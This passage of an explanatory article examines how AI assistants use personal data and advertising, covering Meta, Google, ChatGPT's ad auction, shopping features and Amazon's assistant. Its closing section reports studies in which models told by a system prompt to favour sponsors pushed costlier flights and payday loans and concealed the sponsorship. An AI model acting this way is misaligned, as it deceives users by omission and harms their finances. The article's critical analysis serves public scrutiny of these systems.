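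GPT 5.1 was the newest of the five models, and neither kind of personal context changed its behaviour significantly. This shows that a profile doesn't always make an assistant more flattering, though one model isn't enough to establish a trend. The Llama result deserves less weight because long contexts sometimes made that model produce gibberish, and the researchers had to discard 38% of the chat histories for it. They also couldn't test the memory features of ChatGPT or Gemini, because the companies don't make them available to outside software. The sizes in the table were measured with a simple home-made memory, on models that the companies have since replaced.

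### Politics and persuasion

The same students also rated political explanations. For each of ten topics, such as immigration or taxes, a model described one policy the US government could adopt, once with the student's chat history and once without. The student then rated on a four-point scale how closely each version reflected their own views. On average, the history made no significant difference to the ratings for either model tested, Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT 4.1 Mini.

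Chat histories that revealed the student's politics affected the explanations somewhat more than histories full of statistics homework, which had little effect. The researchers asked each model to guess the student's politics and asked the student to grade the guess. When the guess was very accurate, the explanations were about a quarter to half a point closer to the student's views than when the model couldn't guess at all.

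Jain and colleagues didn't measure whether the model changed anyone's opinions, so their study doesn't show whether personal data makes a model more persuasive. Their result could point either way. A model that drifts towards what the user already thinks is unlikely to change their mind, but a model that can guess a stranger's politics from their homework questions might also be able to pick the argument most likely to persuade them. To find out, an experimenter would have the model argue for the same position to two randomly chosen groups, give it personal data about only one of them, and compare people's opinions before and after.

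### From the chat into the feed

In the examples so far, the data stays with the assistant or goes into training it. Since 16 December 2025, Meta has also used what people say to Meta AI, by text or voice, in the recommender systems that help choose the posts, videos and adverts they see on Facebook and Instagram. Meta (2025) gives the example of someone who chats about hiking and then sees suggestions for hiking groups, friends' posts about trails, and adverts for boots.

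A chat about hiking changes the feed's predictions, such as the probability that this user will click on a post about trails, but not its weights. Meta described chats as one more signal alongside likes and posts, but they can be much more informative. Liking a photo of a mountain only weakly suggests an interest in hiking, whereas a person planning a hike may tell the assistant where they are going, when, and that their old boots leak. Chats can also be misleading, since someone who asks how to prepare for a compulsory office hike may not want to join a hiking group.

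Data also flows the other way. Jain and colleagues mention in passing that the Meta AI app uses activity on Facebook and Instagram to tailor its replies. The policy concerns Meta's feeds and adverts. It makes saleable facts about users more valuable to the company, but it is not evidence that Meta trains the assistant to draw them out.

Meta said the change would apply in "most regions". Fortune (2025), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the change would exclude the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea, at least at first, and that Meta would not use conversations from before the start date.

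Elsewhere, Meta offered no opt-out at the announcement, and a second Fortune (2025) article said the only way for users to keep their chats out of the system was not to use Meta AI at all. They can still adjust their feeds and advert preferences afterwards. If they use Meta AI on WhatsApp and haven't linked that account to their others through Meta's Accounts Center, Meta doesn't use those chats to personalise their other accounts.

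Meta also promised not to show adverts based on conversations about religion, sexual orientation, politics, health, ethnic origin, philosophical beliefs or trade union membership. The promise covers only adverts, so it leaves open whether a conversation about an illness could affect which posts a user sees.

Google has taken a step in the same direction, but only for people who connect their apps. Its privacy policy used to rule out personalised adverts based on the content of Gmail, Drive or Photos. On 16 October 2026, Google added an exception for content that users make available to other Google services that carry personalised adverts. It gives Search, including AI Mode, as an example. *Blink and you missed it* (Ghedin, 2026) shows the old and new wording side by side.

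Google says it won't base adverts directly on anyone's inbox or photo library. The word "directly" limits this promise, as it does with training. *The ad exception for Gmail and Photos data in Google's privacy policy* (2026), from the anoni.net community, compares the statement with Google's help page, under which Search may use summaries, excerpts and inferences from emails and photos to choose adverts. Connecting Gmail once also gives all of Google's Search services access to it, including Maps, Shopping, Flights and the article feed Discover. Advertisers don't see the inbox, and Google excludes sensitive categories such as health and religion.

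Unlike Meta's users, Google's can use the assistant while withholding the data. Withholding it later is less effective. Sood (2026) warned in *Google makes a privacy policy exception to use your Gmail and Photos* that what Google has already saved in a user's Search history may remain there after the user disconnects Gmail or even deletes the original email.

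## How are adverts in ChatGPT chosen, and how separate are they from its answers?

OpenAI shows adverts in ChatGPT itself, usually below the reply, whereas Meta and Google can use what people tell an assistant to choose adverts that appear elsewhere, in a feed or in search results. Only adults on ChatGPT's free and Go plans see adverts, and OpenAI withholds them from accounts it believes belong to people under 18. Free users can switch adverts off if they accept fewer messages a day.

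When the trial began in February 2026, OpenAI promised that adverts would not influence ChatGPT's answers, which it calls answer independence. On 21 October, it described the system behind the adverts in a post listed on its *Engineering* page as *How we built ChatGPT's novel ad stack for user trust and relevance*.

### From a conversation to an advert

OpenAI illustrated the trial with a picture of a chat in which ChatGPT gives tips for planning a potluck meal. An advert for an enchilada kit, labelled as sponsored, appears below the tips.

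EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes how the system matches a chat to adverts. First it turns the conversation into search queries and embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. Texts about similar things get similar lists, so an advert for tortillas can closely match a chat about enchiladas even if the two have no words in common. Comparing the chat with every advert would be slow, so the system uses an index that finds near matches quickly but sometimes misses one.

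A language model that OpenAI has post-trained for the job also reads the chat and nominates adverts. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes it as a custom model that interprets what the user wants over several turns. If the potluck planner's latest message is "How much should I make for twelve?", the model can use the earlier messages to identify the subject as enchiladas rather than punch or party hats.

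The candidates then go through checks for eligibility, relevance and engagement. Other filters apply the advertiser's targeting and OpenAI's policies, remove duplicates, and manage budgets, for instance by holding a campaign back so that it doesn't spend its daily budget too early. An auction, not the language model, decides which advert appears and what it costs. At the last check, the system can drop an advert that is inappropriate or arrives too late to display. Finally, another model writes a neutral introduction for the advert.

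Advertisers can influence the matching by supplying what OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* calls context hints, which describe the conversations, topics or keywords where their product might be relevant. The hints guide the system but don't guarantee that an advert will appear in any particular chat. The system also considers the advert's text and the page it links to. If the user has left advert personalisation on, the system can also draw on their wider use of ChatGPT, which in the February trial included past chats and reactions to earlier adverts.

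OpenAI can also edit the advert. According to MediaPost's *OpenAI Unveils New, Autonomous Ad Enhancements* (2026), an automated process may change headlines, resize images, translate text or adjust the link to make an advert more relevant. A new headline can make an advert match a chat better without any change to the product. For example, the system might rewrite "Mexican dinner kit" as "Feed your whole potluck" even though the kit only serves four.

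Most of this process resembles a feed recommender. ChatGPT therefore already uses predicted engagement, as well as a language model that OpenAI trained to pick adverts, but both are part of the advertising system, not the model that wrote the potluck tips.

### How money and relevance combine

OpenAI says that it chooses among eligible adverts with a "relevance-weighted, second-price auction". In a textbook version, each advertiser states the most it will pay for a click, and the system multiplies that bid by a relevance score:

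score = bid × relevance

Suppose three advertisers compete for the ad slot under the potluck tips. Their bids fall within the $3 to $5 range OpenAI recommends for a starting maximum bid, and the relevance scores are invented.

| Advert | Maximum bid per click | Relevance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enchilada kit | $3 | 0.8 | **2.40** |
| Grocery delivery | $4 | 0.5 | 2.00 |
| Credit card | $5 | 0.2 | 1.00 |

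The enchilada kit wins despite having the lowest bid. The credit card company would have to bid more than $12 a click to beat it, since 12 × 0.2 = 2.40.

"Second-price" refers to what the winner pays, which is the least it could have bid and still won. If the winner has relevance r₁, and the runner-up has bid b₂ and relevance r₂, the price is

price = (b₂ × r₂) / r₁

For the enchilada kit, this comes to 2.00/0.8, or $2.50 a click. If the advert's relevance had been a perfect 1, the advertiser would have paid only $2, so a well-matched advert costs less per click.

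The rule also gives advertisers a reason to bid what a click is worth to them, at least when there is only one ad slot. Suppose a click is worth $3 to the kit's maker. Bidding $3.50 wouldn't change the price. Bidding $2.40 would lower its score to 1.92, and the maker would lose clicks it could have bought for $2.50.

A higher bid can still beat a more relevant advert, however. If the grocer raised its bid to $5, its score would be 2.50 and it would win, paying $4.80, although the kit suits the conversation better. Under the rule OpenAI announced in February, the advertiser most relevant to the chat came first, so the kit would have kept its place.

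OpenAI has not published its exact formula, and the ranking depends heavily on what it counts as relevance. We can see this by adding a fourth advert to the example, for a "free" box of snacks, with a bid of $2. A judge gives it a relevance of 0.3 because it has little to do with potlucks, but 3% of people who see it click on it, compared with 1% for the enchilada kit. If relevance means how well the advert fits the chat, the snack box scores 0.60 and comes last. If it means the chance of a click, the score is the bid multiplied by that chance, which is roughly what OpenAI could expect to earn each time it shows the advert. The snack box then scores 6 cents and the kit 3 cents.

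OpenAI's system evidently uses both kinds of information, since it checks relevance and engagement separately and the company says it selects adverts by "expected relevance and outcomes". The company also says the system is designed to maximise value for both advertisers and users. These statements don't specify how much less relevant an advert can be and still be chosen because more people click on it.

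### From relevance to purchases

In December 2025, Search Engine Land's *OpenAI discusses an ad-driven strategy centered on ChatGPT scale and media partnerships* relayed a report that early discussions pointed to adverts either within the AI's responses or alongside them. OpenAI chose to put them alongside and has kept them separate from the text of the answer since then, but by November 2026 it had changed much else about the adverts.

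| | February 2026 | By early November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Announced rule for choosing | The advert most relevant to the chat comes first | An auction weighs bids by relevance |
| What advertisers pay for | Views | Views or clicks, with the option of aiming for purchases |
| What OpenAI reports to them | Totals such as views and clicks | Also purchases and other actions on their own sites |
| Where adverts appear | Apart from the answer, with a label | Also during image generation, in a US test |
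| What a click can open | The advertiser's page | Also a chat with the advertiser's agent, in a test |

At first, advertisers paid for every thousand times ChatGPT showed their advert. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT ads just went cost-per-click* reports that in late March, the advert-buying company StackAdapt was offering prices as low as $15 per thousand views, a quarter of the rate at launch, according to a leaked sales document. On 5 May, OpenAI's *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads* (2026) announced bidding per click and a trial version of Ads Manager, which lets businesses set up their own campaigns.

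Charging per click shifts some of the risk to OpenAI. At $60 per thousand views, OpenAI earns the same whether or not anyone clicks. At $3 a click, it needs 2% of viewers to click to earn that much. This gives it a reason to avoid showing users irrelevant adverts, which they mostly won't click on, but also to favour adverts that attract clicks, like the box of snacks.

Advertisers can now instead ask the system to find people who are likely to buy or take some other step, such as starting a subscription. Suppose the kit's maker will spend $30 to gain a customer. Clicks from people asking what a meal kit is might lead to a purchase one time in a hundred, making each worth 30 cents, while clicks from people comparing the prices of two kits might do so one time in ten, making each worth $3. A system that can tell the two kinds of chat apart will compete much harder for the second.

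One common type of campaign aimed at purchases still bills the advertiser for each click, whether or not the person buys anything. OpenAI's *Frequently asked questions* for advertisers says the company's goal in such campaigns is to improve results, "not simply use the full budget".

To predict purchases, the system needs data on who bought something. OpenAI's *Ads* page for developers describes two tools for collecting it. The pixel is code on a shop's website that reports events such as orders. The Conversions API lets the shop's own computers send the same kind of report. OpenAI uses these reports to improve campaigns as well as measure them, so a purchase on a shop's website can affect which adverts ChatGPT shows later.

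Advertisers also have more ways to buy adverts in ChatGPT. Hale's *More ads are coming to ChatGPT as Amazon signs new OpenAI deal* (2026) reported in September that OpenAI was opening ChatGPT to Amazon's advertisers. By then OpenAI had tens of thousands of advertisers and was earning $1 billion a year from them at its current rate, according to its *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). In November OpenAI added Magnite and PubMatic, whose software places adverts across many websites. Advertisers can use them to set budgets and bids and upload adverts, but OpenAI still decides which adverts appear and where (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Adds Magnite and PubMatic as ChatGPT Ad Buying Channels*, 2026).

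Those two deals were meant to fill unused advert space, according to The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space*. Having more advertisers in the auction could help users, since a chat about repairing a clarinet would be more likely to show an advert for clarinet pads. But space can also go unused because no available advert was relevant enough, and a company keen to fill it might accept less relevant ones.

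### What an advertiser can find out

OpenAI promises that advertisers receive only aggregate figures and never see a user's chats, memories or personal details. An advertiser can still infer something about a person who clicks on an advert.

Suppose a furniture shop creates a group of adverts with hints about moving to a new city. OpenAI lets advertisers add a fixed tag to an advert's link, which stays in place when someone clicks. If the shop uses a separate tag for this group, it can tell which visitors came from these adverts and guess that they have been talking to ChatGPT about moving. If a visitor then buys a sofa, the shop can connect that guess to a name and address, even though OpenAI hasn't shared any of the chat. The guess may be wrong, since hints don't limit an advert to particular conversations. Adverts on search engines and social media allow similar inferences, but people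 tell an assistant more before they click.

In late October, Rijo (2026), in *StackAdapt lets advertisers retarget ChatGPT ad viewers on CTV and display*, reported that StackAdapt was letting advertisers reach people who had been shown their adverts in ChatGPT, even if they had ignored them, on internet-connected televisions and other websites. Advertisers could combine this with their own customer records. To reach the same person again, someone has to match the view in ChatGPT to a household or device, and Rijo found no explanation of how or where that happens. Without one, the product is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that advertisers receive only aggregate data. StackAdapt might do the matching without showing advertisers any individual's data, which would be technically consistent with that statement, but users who then saw the same product advertised on their television would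 probably not be very reassured.

### Adverts in the wrong place

In March, OpenAI said that users rarely dismissed adverts and that relevance was improving. A low dismissal rate is weak evidence of relevance, because people used to scrolling past adverts seldom bother to close them.

MediaPost's *ChatGPT Serves Ads In Results On Irrelevant Topics, Data Shows* (2026) was less favourable, reporting in August that ChatGPT found places for adverts and produced clicks at a reasonable rate, but that problems began after the click. This would be expected if the system had become better at predicting clicks than at predicting whether people wanted the product. The advert for the snack box would look successful in a report on clicks, and the advertiser would discover the problem only when it counted its sales.

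*OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026), which relays an OpenAI announcement, reports better results. WeightWatchers paid 15.3% less for each new customer attributed to ChatGPT adverts than it typically paid through search adverts. At the leather goods company Portland Leather, 93% of visitors who arrived from ChatGPT adverts were new. OpenAI picked these examples to attract advertisers, and the figures come from companies that sell advert measurement.

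A measurement company usually attributes a purchase to an advert if the buyer clicked on it beforehand, but some of those buyers would have bought anyway. For example, a person who asks ChatGPT about WeightWatchers and then clicks on the company's advert may have already decided to join. Finding out how many would have bought anyway requires withholding the advert from some people at random, or running it in only some regions, and comparing total sales. OpenAI is exploring regional experiments with three partners. One of them, WorkMagic, has reported a statistically significant rise in purchases for the wellness brand Dose.

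A relevant advert can also be inappropriate for the conversation. OpenAI's February rules kept adverts away from sensitive or regulated subjects such as health, mental health and politics. Its October announcement described guardrails that assess whether a conversation is suitable for any advertising and help keep adverts out of emotionally vulnerable contexts. Suitability can be hard to judge. A request for low-calorie dinners could come from a keen cook, a person trying to lose a few pounds or a teenager with an eating disorder who has lied about their age. An advert for a weight-loss programme may be acceptable for the first two, but not for the teenager. The only clue may come several messages in, so there is good reason to check again just before the advert appears.

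It matters who sees the adverts, as well as what they are about. *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026) examines this question for the free and low-cost plans, using a large-scale analysis. Some of the unevenness is built into the product, since people who can afford Plus see no adverts. An auction can add to this unevenness without anyone intending it. Suppose an employer advertises a job to everyone, while cosmetics companies bid heavily for chats that mostly women start. The job advert will lose more auctions in those chats, and fewer women will see it. Neither the employer nor OpenAI has to target men for this to happen, so checking the advertisers' settings wouldn't reveal it. A researcher would have to record which adverts different people receive.

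### What answer independence covers

As before, let q be the conversation, m the stored material about the user and θ the model's internal numbers, and let *a* be the advert that wins the auction. In its narrowest sense, answer independence means that

P(reply | m, q, a; θ) = P(reply | m, q; θ)

So the potluck planner would get the same tips whether the advert below was for enchiladas or credit cards, apart from the random variation between any two replies.

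OpenAI's design supports this claim fairly well. According to EconoTimes, the advertising services, models and code are separate from the system that writes the replies, and a delay or failure on the advertising side doesn't hold up an answer. So although the advertising system receives the conversation, ChatGPT can write its answer without any information about which advert has been chosen, or whether there is one.

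Outsiders could test whether adverts change ChatGPT's answers. Free users can switch adverts off, so a researcher could ask the same questions many times from two sets of free accounts, one with adverts and one without, and compare which brands the answers mention. Both sets would have to be on the free plan, because subscribers may be using a different model. OpenAI said in March that adverts had had no effect on its measures of consumer trust. But users can't compare the answer they got with the one they would have had without adverts, so their trust doesn't show whether the answer changed.

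Separate code gives much weaker protection against changes to θ. Suppose OpenAI is choosing between two versions of its model, and raters like both equally. When a user asks how to seat twelve people, version A suggests borrowing a table from a neighbour, while version B compares folding tables to buy. Adverts bring in $4 per thousand replies from version A and $6 from version B, because someone who has just read about folding tables is more likely to click on one. If the company used income to break the tie, it would release version B, and everyone's answers would suggest buying things slightly more often. This would happen without any advert entering the context or any advertiser asking for it. The equation above would still hold, because it compares replies from the same θ. The researcher's test wouldn't detect the change either, because both sets of accounts would be using version B.

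The example is hypothetical. OpenAI says that it optimises answers for what is most helpful to the user, and if it keeps to that, it can't choose models by advertising income. But this part of the promise depends on managers' decisions, and no arrangement of servers can enforce it. In May, Asad Awan, who works on advertising at OpenAI, made what sounds like a broader commitment. Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026) quotes him telling reporters that adverts "do not influence the core organic model". Read literally, this covers how OpenAI trains and selects the model as well as what the model writes in a chat. The commitment would be more useful as a written policy that named the measures OpenAI uses to compare versions. Without one, outsiders could still compare successive models to see whether they increasingly suggest a purchase when borrowing or mending would do. Even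 a clear trend could have other causes, such as raters who like specific products.

The company also influences which conversations take place, through what it suggests on an empty screen and which features it promotes. A chat about choosing a laptop is worth more to advertisers than one about a poem. A company could steer people towards conversations about laptops and still answer every question about either subject impartially. OpenAI's rule against adverts near health and politics widens this difference in value, because those conversations bring in no advertising money.

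OpenAI announced a visual advert format on 5 October in *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026). These adverts appear while the user waits for ChatGPT to generate an image. OpenAI labels them and keeps them separate from the image. The labelling and separation matter more here than for an advert under a block of text, because both the advert and the answer are pictures.

The other is the Sponsored Agent, which OpenAI began testing in September. OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* describes how someone who clicks on an advert can start a conversation with an agent that the business sponsors. Answer independence doesn't cover this agent's replies, because they are not ChatGPT's answers. That is acceptable in principle, as it is for a salesperson in a shop, but the user has come from an assistant that promises impartial advice and is still typing questions and getting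 fluent replies in the same app. A label at the top of the chat may be enough at first, but the user may forget it as the conversation goes on.

Google instead separates adverts by product, showing them in Search, including AI Mode, but not in the Gemini app. In January 2026, two days before OpenAI announced its trial, Google insisted that it had no current plans for adverts in the app, according to Goldman (2026), in *ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins*. Without adverts in the app, users don't have to wonder whether one has affected an answer. But Google also builds AI Mode on Gemini models, so keeping adverts out of the app doesn't separate the models from its advertising business, and Google could still decide to add adverts to the app later.

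## How do assistants choose products, and does a seller's money change the choice?

OpenAI places its adverts outside ChatGPT's answers, but many of the answers are about what to buy. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026) cites a large 2025 study of ChatGPT use, in which product and service recommendations made up about 2% of conversations. Being the assistant's first choice may be worth more to a seller than an advert below the answer. A seller's money could influence the answer through a fee on each sale, paid placement on the pages the assistant reads, or an instruction to the model to favour that seller.

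### How ChatGPT builds a buyer's guide

ChatGPT answers simple questions, such as the price of a kettle, in the usual way. OpenAI's *Introducing shopping research in ChatGPT* (2025) describes a separate feature for harder choices, released in November 2025. One of its examples is a request for the quietest cordless vacuum cleaner for a small flat. ChatGPT first asks about things like the budget, who the item is for and which features matter. If memory is on, it also uses what it has stored about the user.

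ChatGPT then searches the web for prices, availability, reviews, specifications and pictures, and shows the user products as it finds them. The user can mark each one "Not interested" or "More like this", and the search adapts. After a few minutes, it presents a guide to the top products and their differences and trade-offs. The user can click through to a shop.

The two buttons resemble the feedback buttons on a feed, but OpenAI describes them as steering only the search in progress. The feature runs on a version of GPT-5 mini that OpenAI trained for shopping with reinforcement learning, which strengthens behavior that earns a high score. OpenAI says it taught the model to read trusted sites, cite reliable sources and combine information from many of them. It hasn't published the scoring rule, and it mentions no reward for clicks or sales.

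To test the model, OpenAI wrote difficult requests with many constraints and measured product accuracy, the percentage of products in each response that met the user's requirements, such as price, colour and material. If a guide lists ten vacuum cleaners and four are over budget, it scores at most 60%.

Reports of the results disagree. Search Engine Journal gave 52% for shopping research and 37% for ChatGPT's ordinary search. Ecommerce Germany's *Introducing shopping research in ChatGPT* also listed 56% and 64%, and assigned the 64% to ordinary search. OpenAI said the shopping model did better than its other models, so the 64% probably belongs to shopping research. Whichever figure is right, more than a third of the products failed to meet the requirements, although OpenAI chose hard requests on purpose.

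Product accuracy also doesn't measure favouritism. If six vacuum cleaners meet every requirement, a guide scores 100% whether it puts the best machine first or always puts the same manufacturer's model first. To judge the order, users have to rely on OpenAI's statement that results are "organic", meaning that nobody has paid for a place in them. OpenAI also says it never shares users' chats with retailers.

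### A fee on the sale

Two months earlier, OpenAI had started earning a fee on what people bought through Instant Checkout, which let users in the United States pay for an item without leaving the chat. The first sellers were on the craft marketplace Etsy. The merchant paid the fee on each completed purchase. According to eWeek's *You Can Now Pay for Stuff in ChatGPT*, OpenAI called the fee small but didn't disclose its size, and would refund it if the customer returned the product.

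OpenAI said that the fee did not influence product results, and that ChatGPT didn't prefer items with Instant Checkout. But according to the same announcement, when several merchants sold the same product, ChatGPT ranked them by availability, price, quality, whether they were the primary seller, and whether they had Instant Checkout enabled.

Suppose two shops sell the same teapot at the same price, and only one has Instant Checkout. The feature shouldn't affect whether ChatGPT recommends this teapot over another, but it could decide which shop gets the sale, and OpenAI earned a fee only from the shop that had it. OpenAI justified the rule by the user's experience, and paying inside the chat is convenient. Because convenience and income both favored the same shop, outsiders couldn't tell from the ranking which one mattered to OpenAI. A shop with Instant Checkout that charges $2 more would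 be a clearer test, but OpenAI didn't say how much weight each factor had, so outsiders can't say how ChatGPT would have ranked that shop.

OpenAI announced a change to this arrangement in March 2026. Its *Powering Product Discovery in ChatGPT* (2026) said the first version of Instant Checkout had not been flexible enough, and that OpenAI would let merchants use their own checkouts while it concentrated on helping people find products. According to Modern Retail, several people involved said the programme hadn't driven sales, and a report in The Information said users were researching products in ChatGPT but not buying them there.

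Shops now send ChatGPT product feeds, which are files listing their goods, prices and promotions. Target, Sephora, Best Buy and several other large American retailers had joined by the time this was announced, and the shop-software company Shopify supplies its merchants' data automatically. A customer who buys from a Shopify merchant pays in the merchant's online store, which opens inside the ChatGPT app. Walmart has built an app within ChatGPT, where customers can link their Walmart accounts and pay through Walmart's payment system.

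OpenAI's March announcement mentions no fee on purchases made through a merchant's own checkout. If OpenAI charges none, it has less reason to care which shop wins a sale, and its income from shopping depends more on adverts. Sellers also have influence through their product feeds, because they write the descriptions that ChatGPT reads.

### When the assistant belongs to the shop

Amazon's assistant works inside a shop where Amazon sells its own goods, takes fees from other merchants and charges for adverts. More than 300 million customers used the assistant in 2025, when it was called Rufus. In May 2026, Amazon combined Rufus with its voice assistant, Alexa+, and named the new assistant Alexa for Shopping. Customers had to click an icon to open Rufus, but Alexa for Shopping answers suitable queries in the main search bar by default, according to Bloomberg's *Amazon Puts Alexa Inside the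 Shopping Search Bar in AI Push* (2026).

It can also draw on more personal data than a retailer usually has. What customers say to an Echo speaker at home affects what the assistant suggests when they shop, and Alexa also uses their browsing and purchases. In one of Amazon's examples, a parent and child discuss a science project with the speaker and decide on a model volcano. The next day, the parent asks the shopping app for supplies "for my science fair project that we talked about", and it suggests supplies for the volcano.

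Unlike ChatGPT, Alexa for Shopping includes paid products in the conversation itself. Amazon Ads' *Agentic shopping is here. What does that mean for advertisers?* (2026) says that sponsored products and brands appear "within natural conversation". It calls a customer asking Alexa for the best lamp for a child's room "a fundamentally engaging advertising moment". Advertisers' existing campaigns qualify automatically. Amazon also sells prompts, suggested questions in search results and on product pages that open a chat about the advertiser's product.

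Amazon Ads reports that almost 20% of shoppers who interact with a prompt continue the conversation about that brand, and that adding prompts to one type of advert raises conversions by 6%. These figures measure the advertiser's success and don't show whether shoppers got a good product. Neither of Amazon's announcements contains a promise comparable to OpenAI's promise of answer independence.

In Amazon's defence, its customers know they are in a shop, and some of the assistant's features work against a quick sale. It can show a product's price over the past year, which may persuade someone to wait. It can also find products in other online stores and buy some of them for the customer.

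Earlier evidence about Amazon's own interest comes from its search results. Journalists at The Markup collected pairs of products that Amazon had placed first and second for the same search, then trained a model to predict which of the two came first. The best predictor was whether the brand was Amazon's. *Rule of Thumb* (2026) repeated the analysis with several models of similar accuracy. Amazon's brand was the most important predictor in all of them, but the second most important varied. The brand may not be the cause, since Amazon's products may share some advantage that the journalists couldn't see. The audit also did not cover Amazon's assistant.

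### What models choose when nobody has asked for a favour

To find out whether an assistant favours whoever pays, we first need to know how it chooses without instructions to favour anyone. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop to measure this in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* The page showed two rows of four products, taken from real Amazon listings in one of eight categories, such as toothpaste or washing machines. An AI agent had to choose one for "a typical person" with no particular requirements.

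For each category, the researchers created 500 versions of the page, randomly changing the products' positions, prices, ratings, numbers of reviews and labels. Because the changes were random, the researchers could estimate how much weight each model gave to each feature, separately from the quality of the product. In their formula, product *j* has a total score Uⱼ, and the model chooses it with probability

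P(j) = exp(Uⱼ) / Σₖ exp(Uₖ)

where the sum covers all eight products. For GPT-4.1, the score was

U = −1.61 · ln(price) + 8.30 · rating + 0.74 · ln(reviews) − 0.25 · sponsored + 0.80 · overall pick + …

with further terms for a label saying that few were left, for position and for the product itself. "Sponsored" and "overall pick" equal 1 if the product has that label and 0 otherwise. This is a weighted sum like a feed's, except that no one at OpenAI chose these weights. The researchers inferred them from the model's choices.

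A "Sponsored" label multiplies exp(U) by exp(−0.25), or about 0.78. If GPT-4.1 would otherwise choose a product 10% of the time, the label lowers that to 0.078/(0.078 + 0.9), or 8%. The table shows how various changes affect that 10%. Allouah and colleagues calculated every row except the one on price, which follows from their estimates.

| Change to a product with a 10% chance | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
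|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Price 10% higher | 8.7% | 8.7% | 8.3% |
| Rating 0.1 stars higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| "Overall Pick" label | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |

All three models were slightly less likely to choose sponsored products, an effect about the same as that of a 9% to 17% price rise. The "Overall Pick" label, which the shop itself awards, had a much larger effect in the other direction. So a shop could steer other companies' agents much more effectively with its own endorsements than with adverts.

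Position also had a large effect. Given eight identical products, Claude Sonnet 4 would choose the one in the bottom right corner 4.5% of the time, and one in the middle of the top row about five times as often. An advertiser usually gets a better position along with the label, so the position raises the product's chance of being chosen while the label lowers it. By the same estimates, if a product with a 10% chance of being chosen moved up a row and gained a "Sponsored" label, its chance would rise to about 25% with Claude Sonnet 4 and 20% with GPT-4.1, but only 11% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. These figures ignore the product it displaces. A seller's money can therefore change an agent's choice even if the agent's developer receives nothing and has given it no instructions about sponsors.

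Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference. The effect of position also persisted when the researchers replaced the web page with a plain list of product data, which is closer to what a product feed supplies. Telling the models to put price first, however, made them more sensitive to price and less influenced by "Overall Pick".

Sellers can also influence agents without paying for placement. The researchers had another AI model rewrite one product's description to appeal to the buying agent, without inventing features. On average, this raised the product's share of purchases by 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points, depending on the buying agent. Three quarters of the time the share didn't change significantly, but one phone case gained 23.6 points when Gemini 2.5 Flash was the buyer.

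Some mistakes had nothing to do with marketing. When products were identical except that one was rated 0.1 stars higher, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to choose it 29% of the time. The models also differed in their choices. Claude Sonnet 4 picked one Fitbit watch in 45% of trials, while the other two models picked it in about 25%. After an update, Gemini 2.5 Flash switched from favoring the bottom row to favoring the top one, so a shop could suddenly lose sales without changing anything itself.

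These models are old, and the mock shop had no product pages to read. But *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) found a similar weakness in six leading models from three companies when they were tested on screens designed to influence the user's decision. Longer reasoning changed which kinds of influence worked best on the models but didn't make them immune.

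### Telling the model who the sponsor is

A company can also directly tell its assistant to favour a sponsor by adding a sentence to the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model reads before each conversation. In 2026, two groups of researchers tested how models respond to such a sentence. The researchers wrote the instructions themselves, so their results are not evidence that ChatGPT, or any other assistant now on sale, has been told to favour a sponsor.

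Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, had 23 models act as the assistant of a flight-booking site. The system prompt named some airlines that paid the site a commission and encouraged the model to favour them, but let it decide. A user then asked for a flight from New York to Mumbai. The model had two similar options, and the sponsor's cost roughly twice as much. The researchers chose the sponsors at random for each trial, so a model's bias toward a particular airline couldn't explain the results. They ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of user.

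Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the more expensive flight more than half the time. The researchers then tried other situations. In one, the user had already chosen an airline that wasn't a sponsor, and the researchers checked whether the model brought up a sponsored flight and disclosed the sponsorship. In another, the user wanted help with a maths problem, and the sponsors sold study services. In the last, a user in financial trouble asked for advice, and the sponsors were payday lenders, which make short-term loans at very high cost. The table gives results for four of the stronger models.

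| Model | Recommended the dearer sponsored flight | Hid the sponsorship, when it raised a sponsored flight | Promoted a study service | Promoted a payday lender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 35–38% | 47% | Over 60% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 81–99% | 0% | Over 60% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 65–74% | 39% | Over 60% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% | 95–100% | 25% | 0–1% |

No model did well on every test. Claude 4.5 Opus recommended the more expensive flight least often and almost never suggested a payday lender, but it almost never disclosed the sponsorship when it mentioned a sponsored flight. GPT-5.1 solved the maths problems without advertising anything, but it usually promoted the payday lenders. A company couldn't predict from one of these tests how its assistant would behave in another.

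The researchers found no false statements about the flights in any reply. When models misled users, they did so by leaving things out or emphasising some details over others. In at least 93% of its replies that mentioned the sponsored flight, Grok 4.1 Fast described it more favourably than the flight the user had asked for. Because the sponsors were random, an impartial assistant should have done so at most half the time.

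The models also recommended the more expensive flight to 64% of users whose messages suggested a well-paid occupation, compared with 49% of those who seemed worse off. A surgeon gets nothing for the extra $600, since the flights were otherwise similar, though one could defend the difference on the grounds that the money matters less to a surgeon than to a cleaner. Raising the site's commission from 1% to 20% had a less consistent effect than changing the user's wealth. This suggests the models were mostly following a request to promote certain airlines, not maximising the site's income, although many already recommended the sponsor so often that a higher commission could not have increased recommendations much.

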